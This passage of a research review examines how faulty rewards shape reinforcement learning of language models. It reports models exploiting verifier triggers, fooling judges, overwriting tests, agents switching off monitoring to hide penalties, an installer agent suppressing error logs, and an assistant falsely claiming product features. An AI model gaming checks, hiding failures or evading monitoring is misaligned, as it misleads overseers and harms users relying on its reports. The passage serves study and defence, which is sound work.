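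When Zhu and Kang used random integers as reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Random references would be expected to do less harm than familiar mistakes, because a model will rarely write the required number, and giving nearly every answer a reward of zero is close to giving no rewards. Group normalisation may be partly responsible for the drop. If one answer in a group of 16 matches by luck, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of almost 4, so the few accidental matches produce large updates.

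Errors can also persist without doing measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time. These tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions of the model scored within 0.20 points of each other on new tasks. Two other model families gave similar results.

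Unlike the wrong references, lenient tests still reward correct programs. A right answer on a lenient task receives at least as much reward as a wrong one, so *J* for that task can fall to zero but not below. Zhang also found that the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and that the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. About half of the apparent false positives were real bugs, and the rest came from quirks of the tests. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps, so the result doesn't rule out harm in longer runs, especially if a model learns to trigger such errors.

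### Right answers that earn nothing

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question. If all the answers get the same reward, subtracting the average leaves zero for each, and the question contributes nothing to the update. This happens even with a perfect verifier when questions are much too easy or much too hard, but false negatives make it more common. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight are wrong in 43% of groups. If the verifier also rejects 40% of right answers, all eight get zero in 61% of groups.

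When the verifier rejects every answer in a group, a false negative has the same effect as a missing reward, because the model doesn't learn from the right answer but learns nothing false either. In a group with both accepted and rejected answers, a false negative can teach the model something false. For example, if the verifier accepts one right answer and rejects another because of its format, the update makes the rejected answer less likely.

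Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a widely used rule-based maths checker is wrong when it rejects an answer. They collected 226,000 rejected answers and had two language models judge them again. The models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found only one mistake. The checker most often wrongly rejected answers because they contained ordinary words, or because of their formatting or notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

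Early in training, the checker found no right answer for 50% of difficult questions, while the language models found none for only 35%. So for 15% of these questions, the model being trained had produced at least one right answer but received no credit. The model learns most from rare successes on hard questions like these. The gap narrowed later in training.

To recover the lost rewards, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to re-examine only the answers that the checker rejects. This added about 6% to the compute used for training. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from one test, which Xu and colleagues had assembled from problems whose answers are hard to check. Its score rose 10 points on that test and changed by about a point in either direction on the other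 three. The checker was also known to fail on the training questions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set.

When an answer runs past the length limit, trainers must choose between a false reward (scoring it as wrong) and a missing one (leaving it out of the update). Gupta and Joshi report that penalising these answers acts like noise, and that leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. With a short limit, many of the unfinished answers would probably have been right.

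### Gains without a signal

A reward decided by a coin toss has a *J* of zero, so the average update should also be zero. Shao and colleagues nevertheless found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations.

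Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change each token's probability. If the limit is a rise of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can't go above 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%, because its limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore blocks more increases for rare tokens than for common ones, so random rewards end up strengthening what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code to work through a problem, which tends to give it the right answer, so strengthening this habit raises its score.

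*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to test problems appearing in the model's training data (contamination). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. The benefit of random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

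A third group of researchers argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and they attribute such gains to how strong the model was before training.

These accounts partly explain different things. Contamination could explain what knowledge the model drew on, but not how random updates brought it out, which clipping could explain. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute is still open. Under all three accounts, the improvement came from something the model had already learned, not from the rewards.

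The same problem affects the experiments on noise. Qwen's rise from 5% to 72% under flipped rewards is weak evidence that the model can learn from a poor signal, because a reward for stock phrases took it to 70%. A fair test has to compare noisy rewards with random or format-only ones, on problems written after the model's training and with more than one model family. Zhu and Kang included a format-only reward and two recent sets of competition problems, but in their maths experiments they trained only a Qwen model, as did most other studies. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

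## What happens when the model can bring about the errors or the gaps?

If a fault in the reward depends on something the model controls, training changes how often the fault occurs. For example, a verifier that wrongly accepts every answer containing a certain word rewards the model for writing that word, and makes more errors as the model uses it more often. In experiments, models mostly learned to work around wrongful rejections, but wrongful acceptances could halt learning or destroy an ability the model already had. A model can also exploit missing rewards if the trainer scores an unobserved outcome as neutral.

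### The feedback loop

Because a reinforcement learner writes the answers that the verifier scores, its habits determine how often the verifier's faults matter.

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers right, and 5% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones contain a word that makes the verifier accept any answer. Accepted answers earn 1 and rejected answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.24. Training makes right answers and wrong answers with the word more likely, and wrong answers without it rarer.

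At the start, this verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, so its Youden's J is 0.95, and the theory of random errors would predict almost normal learning. But if the word spreads to every answer, the verifier accepts all the wrong ones and J falls to 0. If the verifier instead accepted a random 5% of wrong answers, J would stay at 0.95.

### Injecting faults into a perfect verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with deliberately faulty verifiers. The models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers could track the correct (oracle) reward while training on the faulty one. They trained each model for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and at each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions.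 They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier.

Some of the faulty verifiers made random errors. Others rejected correct answers that were in English or in a particular format, such as answers containing the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed equation. A third group accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one or contained a chosen word. The table gives the share of answers each trained model got right on 500 new questions.

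| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with the equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without the equation marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
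| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Training is *ideal* if the verifier makes almost no errors. It is *delayed* if the oracle reward lags behind the ideal run but eventually reaches a similar level. It reaches a *plateau* if the oracle reward rises but levels off too low, and it *collapses* if the oracle reward eventually falls.

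Random errors and wrongful rejections delayed learning. "Delayed" may understate the effect on OLMo when half its right answers were rejected at random, since it was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. When the verifier rejected a format, the models stopped using it and then learned arithmetic from mostly correct rewards.

Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Its false-negative rate began near 100%, then dropped quickly once the models found answers it would accept. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A rewarded answer still had to be correct, so the models had to learn arithmetic as well as the trick. If a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, whatever its form, the models could not get around it and would learn nothing in that subject.

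When a verifier accepts wrong answers, a model can earn the reward without being right. When the verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward of 1, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and training stalled.

The researchers also sampled 16 answers per question and counted the questions with at least one right answer. By this measure, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" fault solved 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% when trained with a perfect verifier. It could still produce right answers, but less reliably. The model trained with the "python" fault solved only 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

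### Fewer errors, worse training

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, so the verifier tolerated errors only above the right answer or only below it. This verifier wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but training went worse than with the two-sided range, especially for OLMo, and could collapse.

A likely reason is that the one-sided range moves the safest answer away from the truth. If the right answer is 100, a model that is unsure of its arithmetic does best by aiming for 100 when the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, but by aiming for about 105 when the verifier accepts only 100 to 110. The researchers also suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. The initial error rate doesn't reveal this because it measures only how many wrong answers the verifier accepts, not where they lie.

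### Why two words had such different effects

The "Certainly" and "python" verifiers had the same kind of fault, but rewarding the word also reinforced the way of answering that came with it. With "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote a program, which they could not run, and made up its output. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

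To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger as the average advantage that GRPO, with a perfect verifier, would give to answers containing the trigger. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The conditional advantage is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others, and negative if they tend to be worse.

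Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and gets four right. The average reward is ½ and the standard deviation is also ½, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase appears in four of the answers, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5 when three of those four are right, and −0.5 when only one is.

The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time choosing a different three-word phrase and having the verifier accept any answer that contained it. Beforehand, they had used 10,240 answers from the untrained model to measure each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage. Four examples show the pattern.

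| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", for instance, the model kept repeating the prompt and never answered. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when they were rare, because they spread along with the correct answers they usually accompanied. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out and did little harm.

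A phrase can die out even when the verifier rewards every answer containing it. When the phrase appears in 5.9% of answers, about 78% of groups of four answers don't contain it. In those groups the verifier makes no errors, and training discourages ways of answering that tend to be wrong, probably including the one that goes with the phrase. When the phrase appears in 12.8% of answers, only about 58% of groups lack it.

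The evidence is limited because each phrase had only one training run and all the phrases had initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, so "common" and "rare" are close together. The measure also requires the trainer to know the trigger in advance, and it depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word had no effect on it, while the fault triggered by "Certainly" made it plateau much lower than the base model did.

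A trigger can also be rewarded too rarely to be worth using. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost normally. These results fit a comparison of average rewards, since answers that rely on the trigger earn about 0.8 or 0.5, and doing the arithmetic earns more once the model's accuracy exceeds that level. Triggers that are hard to control also did less harm. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed.

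The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they all come from one arithmetic task with artificial faults.

### Occasional use of a perfect verifier

A trainer who can't use a perfect verifier at every step might use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between a perfect and a faulty verifier. For faults that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. But the models kept using the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%.

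This works because once every answer contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives them all the same reward. Its false rewards then have the same effect as missing ones, and its steps no longer change the model. From then on, only the perfect verifier's steps change the model, and they teach it to answer correctly as well as use the trigger.

The "python" fault was harder to repair. Training with a perfect verifier at one step in ten still collapsed, only a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step. The faulty steps in between teach the model to stop doing arithmetic. After a collapse, a perfect verifier would probably help little, because at 0.6% accuracy only about 2% of groups of four answers contain a right one, which leaves almost nothing to reward.

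### Faults in real verifiers

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. They call a false positive *exploitable* if the model can produce what triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. They also describe several cases in which nobody introduced the fault deliberately.

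| Verifier | What it wrongly rewarded | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Language model acting as a judge | Stock openings | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| Judge giving yes-or-no verdicts on maths answers | Mostly empty answers | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Logic checker that tests only the predicted labels | Listing labels without finding the rule | True reward levelled off from about step 250 |
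| Tests that the model could overwrite | Overwriting the tests | 99.9% of outputs cheated and 1.2% of programs were right |
| Short test suites for Python tasks | Particular wrong programs | No measurable loss on new tasks |

Language models acting as judges are especially vulnerable, because the same opening can fool them on any question. Single symbols or stock opening phrases got a judge based on Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, and one based on OpenAI's o1 6% of the time. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. In one surveyed study, language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on such a set, but the model being trained learned to fool a fine-tuned verifier, and by about step 450 the verifier's rewards no longer tracked true performance. Another model, which scored individual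 reasoning steps, withstood deliberate attacks, but models trained against it with reinforcement learning still learned to exploit it.

Exploitation can also take time. Models that could overwrite the tests failed in their first attempts, went back to solving the problems, and later succeeded in cheating. They cheated most readily when honest rewards were scarce. A model can learn a trick before reinforcement learning begins. In another study, six models first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

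The short test suites come from Zhang's experiment. Their false positives were probably harmless because no trick worked across tasks. For the largest recurring error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search found no signs of deliberate cheating. When right and wrong programs passed the same tests, both earned the same reward, so training didn't favour the wrong ones. In about 12–14% of the groups with any accepted program, all the accepted programs were wrong, which would have allowed errors to spread. But the share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow over an 800-step follow-up.

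Zhang could predict which tasks would produce false rewards by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running them against a larger set of tests. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards later given in training. This kind of audit finds only errors the model already makes, so it would miss any new way of earning false rewards that the model learns during training.

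A trainer can also repair a judge after finding its triggers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training the judge further on known triggers cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42 and prevented collapse. A new search still found triggers that worked up to 31% of the time. The survey found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

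### Learning through a corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that even a more capable agent cannot, in general, notice that its rewards are false and correct for them. They started from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. They added a corruption function, which may change the reward the agent observes. The agent's task is still to collect as much true reward as possible.

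Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, because water short-circuits its reward sensor. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.4 in the kitchen. The sensor may be accurate, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.6, with the sensor turning every reward *r* into 1 − *r*. The robot would observe the same rewards in either case, however long it explored. Its true rewards under the two explanations add up to 1 at every step, so any behaviour that does well under one does badly under the other.

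Everitt and colleagues used this argument to prove a "no free lunch" theorem. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best behaviour in its world would earn. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. This is the reinforcement-learning version of the problem with false labels, where a learner can't tell a rule from its opposite if either 20% or 80% of the labels could be false.

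An agent can do badly even when the observed reward is corrupt in only a few states. Everitt and colleagues constructed a set of simple environments, with at most two corrupt states, in which an agent could lose almost all the available reward whether it maximised observed reward or treated it only as evidence about the true reward. The second kind of agent fails because it still has to settle on some state, and its observations don't rule out that this state is corrupt.

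The underlying problem is that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state makes the observed reward too high, the agent gets no evidence to the contrary. Everitt and colleagues proposed *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent can also learn about the rewards of other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

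Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and corruption affects what the agent observes from at most one of them. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), because one of the observations may be false. With decoupled feedback, the agent can observe both rewards from each state. If it sees (0, 1) from each, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

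More generally, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, in which case it takes a majority vote. This is the coding-theory rule for a repetition code. If *n* states could report on a reward and *e* of them leave a blank, the vote is certain to be right when

2q + e < n.

A false report again does twice as much harm as a missing one. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only one report per state, so it cannot tolerate even one false report.

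The extra reports help only if the same fault doesn't affect them all. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one where every state is corrupt in the same way. Adding more judges to a verifier may therefore help less than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading judge models whose errors were so correlated that the nine judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

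Where better feedback isn't available, an agent can optimise less hard. A *quantilising* agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest. If high rewards are common and only 0.1% of states are corrupt, Everitt and colleagues' bound limits its average loss to about 6% of the maximum reward. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly all of that maximum, because the corrupt states may be the ones with the highest observed reward.

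### Learning to stay unobserved

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies the corresponding problem with missing rewards. It adds a monitor, which determines when the agent sees its reward. At other times the agent sees a symbol meaning "unobserved", but the reward still counts towards its true total. The agent's actions can switch the monitoring on or off. In one example, a robot spills water while its owner is out, and the spill is just as bad as if the owner had seen it.

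An agent can exploit the gaps if it controls when they occur. Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can choose at each move whether to be monitored. A round trip between B and C gives rewards of −1 and +1, for a total of 0. A round trip between A and B gives −10 and +2, for a total of −8. If the agent treats unobserved rewards as 0, it can turn monitoring off for the −10 move and on for the +2 move. The trip between A and B then appears to give a total of +2, so the agent prefers it.

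Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling unobserved rewards in a three-by-three grid. Reaching the goal added 1 to the agent's reward, stepping on a penalty cell subtracted 10, and each monitored step subtracted 0.2. The best behaviour is to reach the goal without monitoring while avoiding the penalty cells. An agent that scored unobserved rewards as 0 walked across the penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when it was about to earn the reward at the goal. An agent that skipped every update with an unobserved reward ended up asking for monitoring at every step, because it never learned the value of acting without it.

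The false zeros caused the problem, as when an object detector treats every unlabelled region as background. The agent gains by hiding any outcome worse than the value the trainer fills in for missing outcomes, and showing any better one.

Leaving out unscored answers can have a similar effect in GRPO. Suppose a model writes two right answers, four wrong ones and two that the verifier can't read. If the trainer leaves out the unreadable answers, the average reward of the others is ⅓. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each right answer has an advantage of ⅔ and each wrong one −⅓. The unreadable answers have no effect on the update, as if their advantage were 0. A kind of answer that is usually wrong therefore does better if the verifier can't read it. Scoring unreadable answers as wrong removes this incentive. It also produces some false negatives, but models can usually learn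 to avoid them by writing readably.

The method that worked in all of Parisi and colleagues' grids was to learn a reward model. Whenever the agent saw a reward, it updated its average reward for that action in that place, and it used this average whenever the reward was unobserved, so crossing a penalty cell unmonitored counted as −10. The researchers proved that this method finds the best behaviour if the agent can reach every situation from every other, it can observe each reward under at least some monitoring conditions, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. The agent took up to about twice as long to learn as one that always saw its rewards.

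The method can fill the gaps because the reward for an action doesn't depend on whether anyone observes it. The rewards are therefore missing at random, given the agent's situation and choices. The guarantee fails if the monitor shows false rewards. In the example with three places, a monitor that clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 would make the two round trips look equally good.

An agent also has to explore enough to see the rewards. Many algorithms explore optimistically, assuming that untried actions bring high rewards until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) showed how this can fail. An agent in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. If it doesn't press the button, it never gets evidence against its high estimate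 for either coin, so it keeps collecting the nearer one and never learns that the other is worth more. The paper's remedy is to make the agent regularly seek out whichever action it has tried least, even if that action looks bad.

Some rewards may never be observable. Parisi and colleagues imagine a robot that nobody can monitor while it waters plants, though its owner does see it spill water while washing dishes. A reward model that generalised from one room to another might learn that all spills are bad. But its reward estimates for watering the plants would be guesses, and an agent that maximised them could exploit any that were too high.

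*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if some behaviour is best under every reward function the agent can't rule out. If rewards never exceed 1 and the agent knows a place that always gives a reward of 1, it can ignore the unobservable rewards elsewhere. If the best known place gives 0.5, an unobservable reward might be better or worse, and more data won't show which. For rewards that may never be observable, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes choosing the behaviour with the best worst case. A robot that chose this way would have no reason to hide its spills, but it might also leave the plants unwatered.

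## What happens when evaluators must judge what they could not see?

An evaluator who sees only part of an outcome must guess the rest to give a verdict, and training treats the guess as fact. The model then does best by making its work look good, which can mean hiding failures or wasting effort on proving successes. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern, a model that predicts the evaluator's verdicts will score better than one that tells the truth. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" cause a related problem, because they reward the model itself for guessing.

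A monitored agent, like the robot watering plants, receives a symbol for "unobserved" when nobody sees its reward. A model trained on a person's choice between two pieces of work gets no such symbol, because the choice looks the same whether the person checked everything or guessed about half of it. A gap in what the evaluator saw can therefore reach the model as a false signal.

### From a partial view to a reward

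Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a model learns from such choices. A run of the system is a sequence of states *s*, and its return G(s) is the total reward it deserves by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only a record of the run, O(s), such as a log file. The observation function O can give different runs the same record, so the evaluator needs a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that run *s′* produced record *o*. The evaluator values each record at its average return under this belief and chooses between two records according to the Bradley–Terry model.

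Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the following return, up to a constant that makes no difference to behaviour:

G_obs(s) = the average of G(s′) when *s′* is drawn from B(s′ | O(s)).

Training should select the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average true return, J. Instead, it selects the one with the highest J_obs, which is Lang and colleagues' name for the average of G_obs. The two averages are equal if the evaluator sees everything, or if it knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it, because it could then work out the average return without reading any logs. Lang and colleagues consider the second case unrealistic.

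The evaluator overestimates a run if G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates it if G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues define two failures. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, on average, the evaluator overestimates it more than the best policy and its J_obs is higher than the best policy's. It shows *overjustification* if, on average, the evaluator underestimates it less than the best policy but its true return is lower than the best policy's. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

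Their main theorem applies when the run fully determines the record. If training settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't maximise J_obs, then the learned policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference is larger for it. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation must be lower, which is overjustification.

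### The installer that hides its errors

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way deducts a further *r* points, with *r* set here to 1.

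If the log ends after the drivers, the agent may have stopped there (a return of 1) or hidden a failure (a return of −5). An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values this log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure that appears in the log. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three sensible policies compare as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return as the evaluator sees it |
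|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on these verdicts teaches the agent to hide its errors. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 1.5 points on average, entirely because of the failed installations.

To prevent this, the evaluator must be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. If the evaluator assigns probability *h* to a hidden failure, the log is worth 1 − 6h, and hiding is the better policy as long as this is more than −4. For a general penalty *r*, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r). When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different penalties and levels of evaluator suspicion, the agents switched policies exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

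Suspicion also causes harm. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But an evaluator with *h* at 90% values the resulting silent log at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any failure averages −2.5, so training selects that policy even though it is 3.5 points worse than stopping. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

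In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work, and the log stays silent if NumPy installs successfully. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but no level of trust leads to it. Stopping after Python always looks better to the evaluator, because it produces the same silent log as a successful installation without the risk of a logged failure. A trusting evaluator therefore teaches the agent to skip NumPy, while a sceptical one teaches it to print a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read.

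### Correcting for the evaluator's view

A trainer who knows the error rates of false labels can often undo their effect, and a trainer who knows what the evaluator sees and believes can try something similar. The trainer looks for a return function that would produce the evaluator's choices given those beliefs, rather than assuming that the choices reflect the true returns. Lang and colleagues proved that two return functions lead to the same choices exactly when, apart from a constant, their difference averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible record. Collecting more feedback doesn't help the trainer distinguish between such functions.

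In the CUDA example, some of this ambiguity remains. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both have a true return of 11, but if the evaluator thinks them equally likely, returns of 111 with suppression and −89 without it would fit every choice just as well. An agent trained on those returns would always suppress error messages.

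The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The silent log could mean that the agent stopped early or that it installed NumPy quietly. But the rewards that add up to the return for stopping early also appear in runs with clear logs, so the evaluator's other choices determine that return. The return for a quiet installation then follows from the average of the two.

Lang and colleagues tried this correction on four simulated cases in which standard training had chosen the wrong policy. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, but one of those successes was luck, because in theory an ambiguity remained. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. Finding out what a real evaluator believes is harder. As they acknowledge, people don't assign probabilities to complete histories of a computer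 system, and their choices are less consistent than those in the model.

### Ratings given before the outcome

Lang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had limited time or an incomplete view. Evaluators also have an incomplete view when they rate advice before acting on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with a shopping assistant based on Meta's Llama-2-7B. The assistant could see a table of product features that the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the service.

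Liang and colleagues scored each customer's outcome. The score was −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When customers gave ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while this score fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, although none did.

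In a second version, the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving a rating. Satisfaction and the true score then rose together, and the assistant told the customer that no product had 8K resolution. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by giving a false impression. Decoupled feedback gives the household robot the same advantage.

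Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. A study with human users also favoured the assistant trained with hindsight. However, a language model supplied the training feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real customers' ratings would have pushed the assistant towards false claims.

### Two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why asking the model directly what happened may not avoid these problems. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the predictor needs some internal representation of the swap to forecast the video correctly. The trainer adds a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions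 such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representations into human terms, so it answers "no" after the swap. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it answers "yes".

People can label only the cases they can check, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. Leaving out the cases people can't check keeps false labels out of the training data but still gives no basis for choosing between the two reporters. The same problem arises when patches of more than 500 lines have no marks, so the prediction for them depends on the choice of learner.

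If people label the difficult cases anyway, their mistakes can break the tie in favour of the human simulator. If a good fake fooled the labeller in 20 of 10,000 cases, the human simulator would match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator would contradict 20 and so have a higher loss. This applies only to mistakes that a model can predict. If the labeller pressed the wrong button 20 times at random, both reporters' losses would rise equally.

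Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The first is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will report what the evaluator believes. "Fully capable" means that the agent earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances. Much of the conclusion follows from this assumption, because the evaluator's beliefs determine the reward.

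The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label every piece of code in the training set correctly but miss subtle faults in harder code. If the training method doesn't favor any fully capable agent over another, it *may* produce one that predicts the engineer's verdicts instead of whether the code works. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

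### How strong is the argument?

Real training methods favour some models over others that score equally well, and a trainer might be able to choose a method that favours honest answers. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But that dictionary could grow as the predictor becomes larger and less like a human mind, while the model of human reasoning would stay the same size, so at some point the human simulator would be simpler.

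They had more hope for penalising computation time, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but they could still describe cases in which the human simulator would be faster. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter could defeat this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and describing any situation that fits the video.

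Better labels help up to a point. Someone who secretly tampers with the camera knows what happened and can label the case correctly, even if the footage would fool everyone else. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get such cases wrong, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. This second reporter would still fail if the AI system used a trick that no human could understand.

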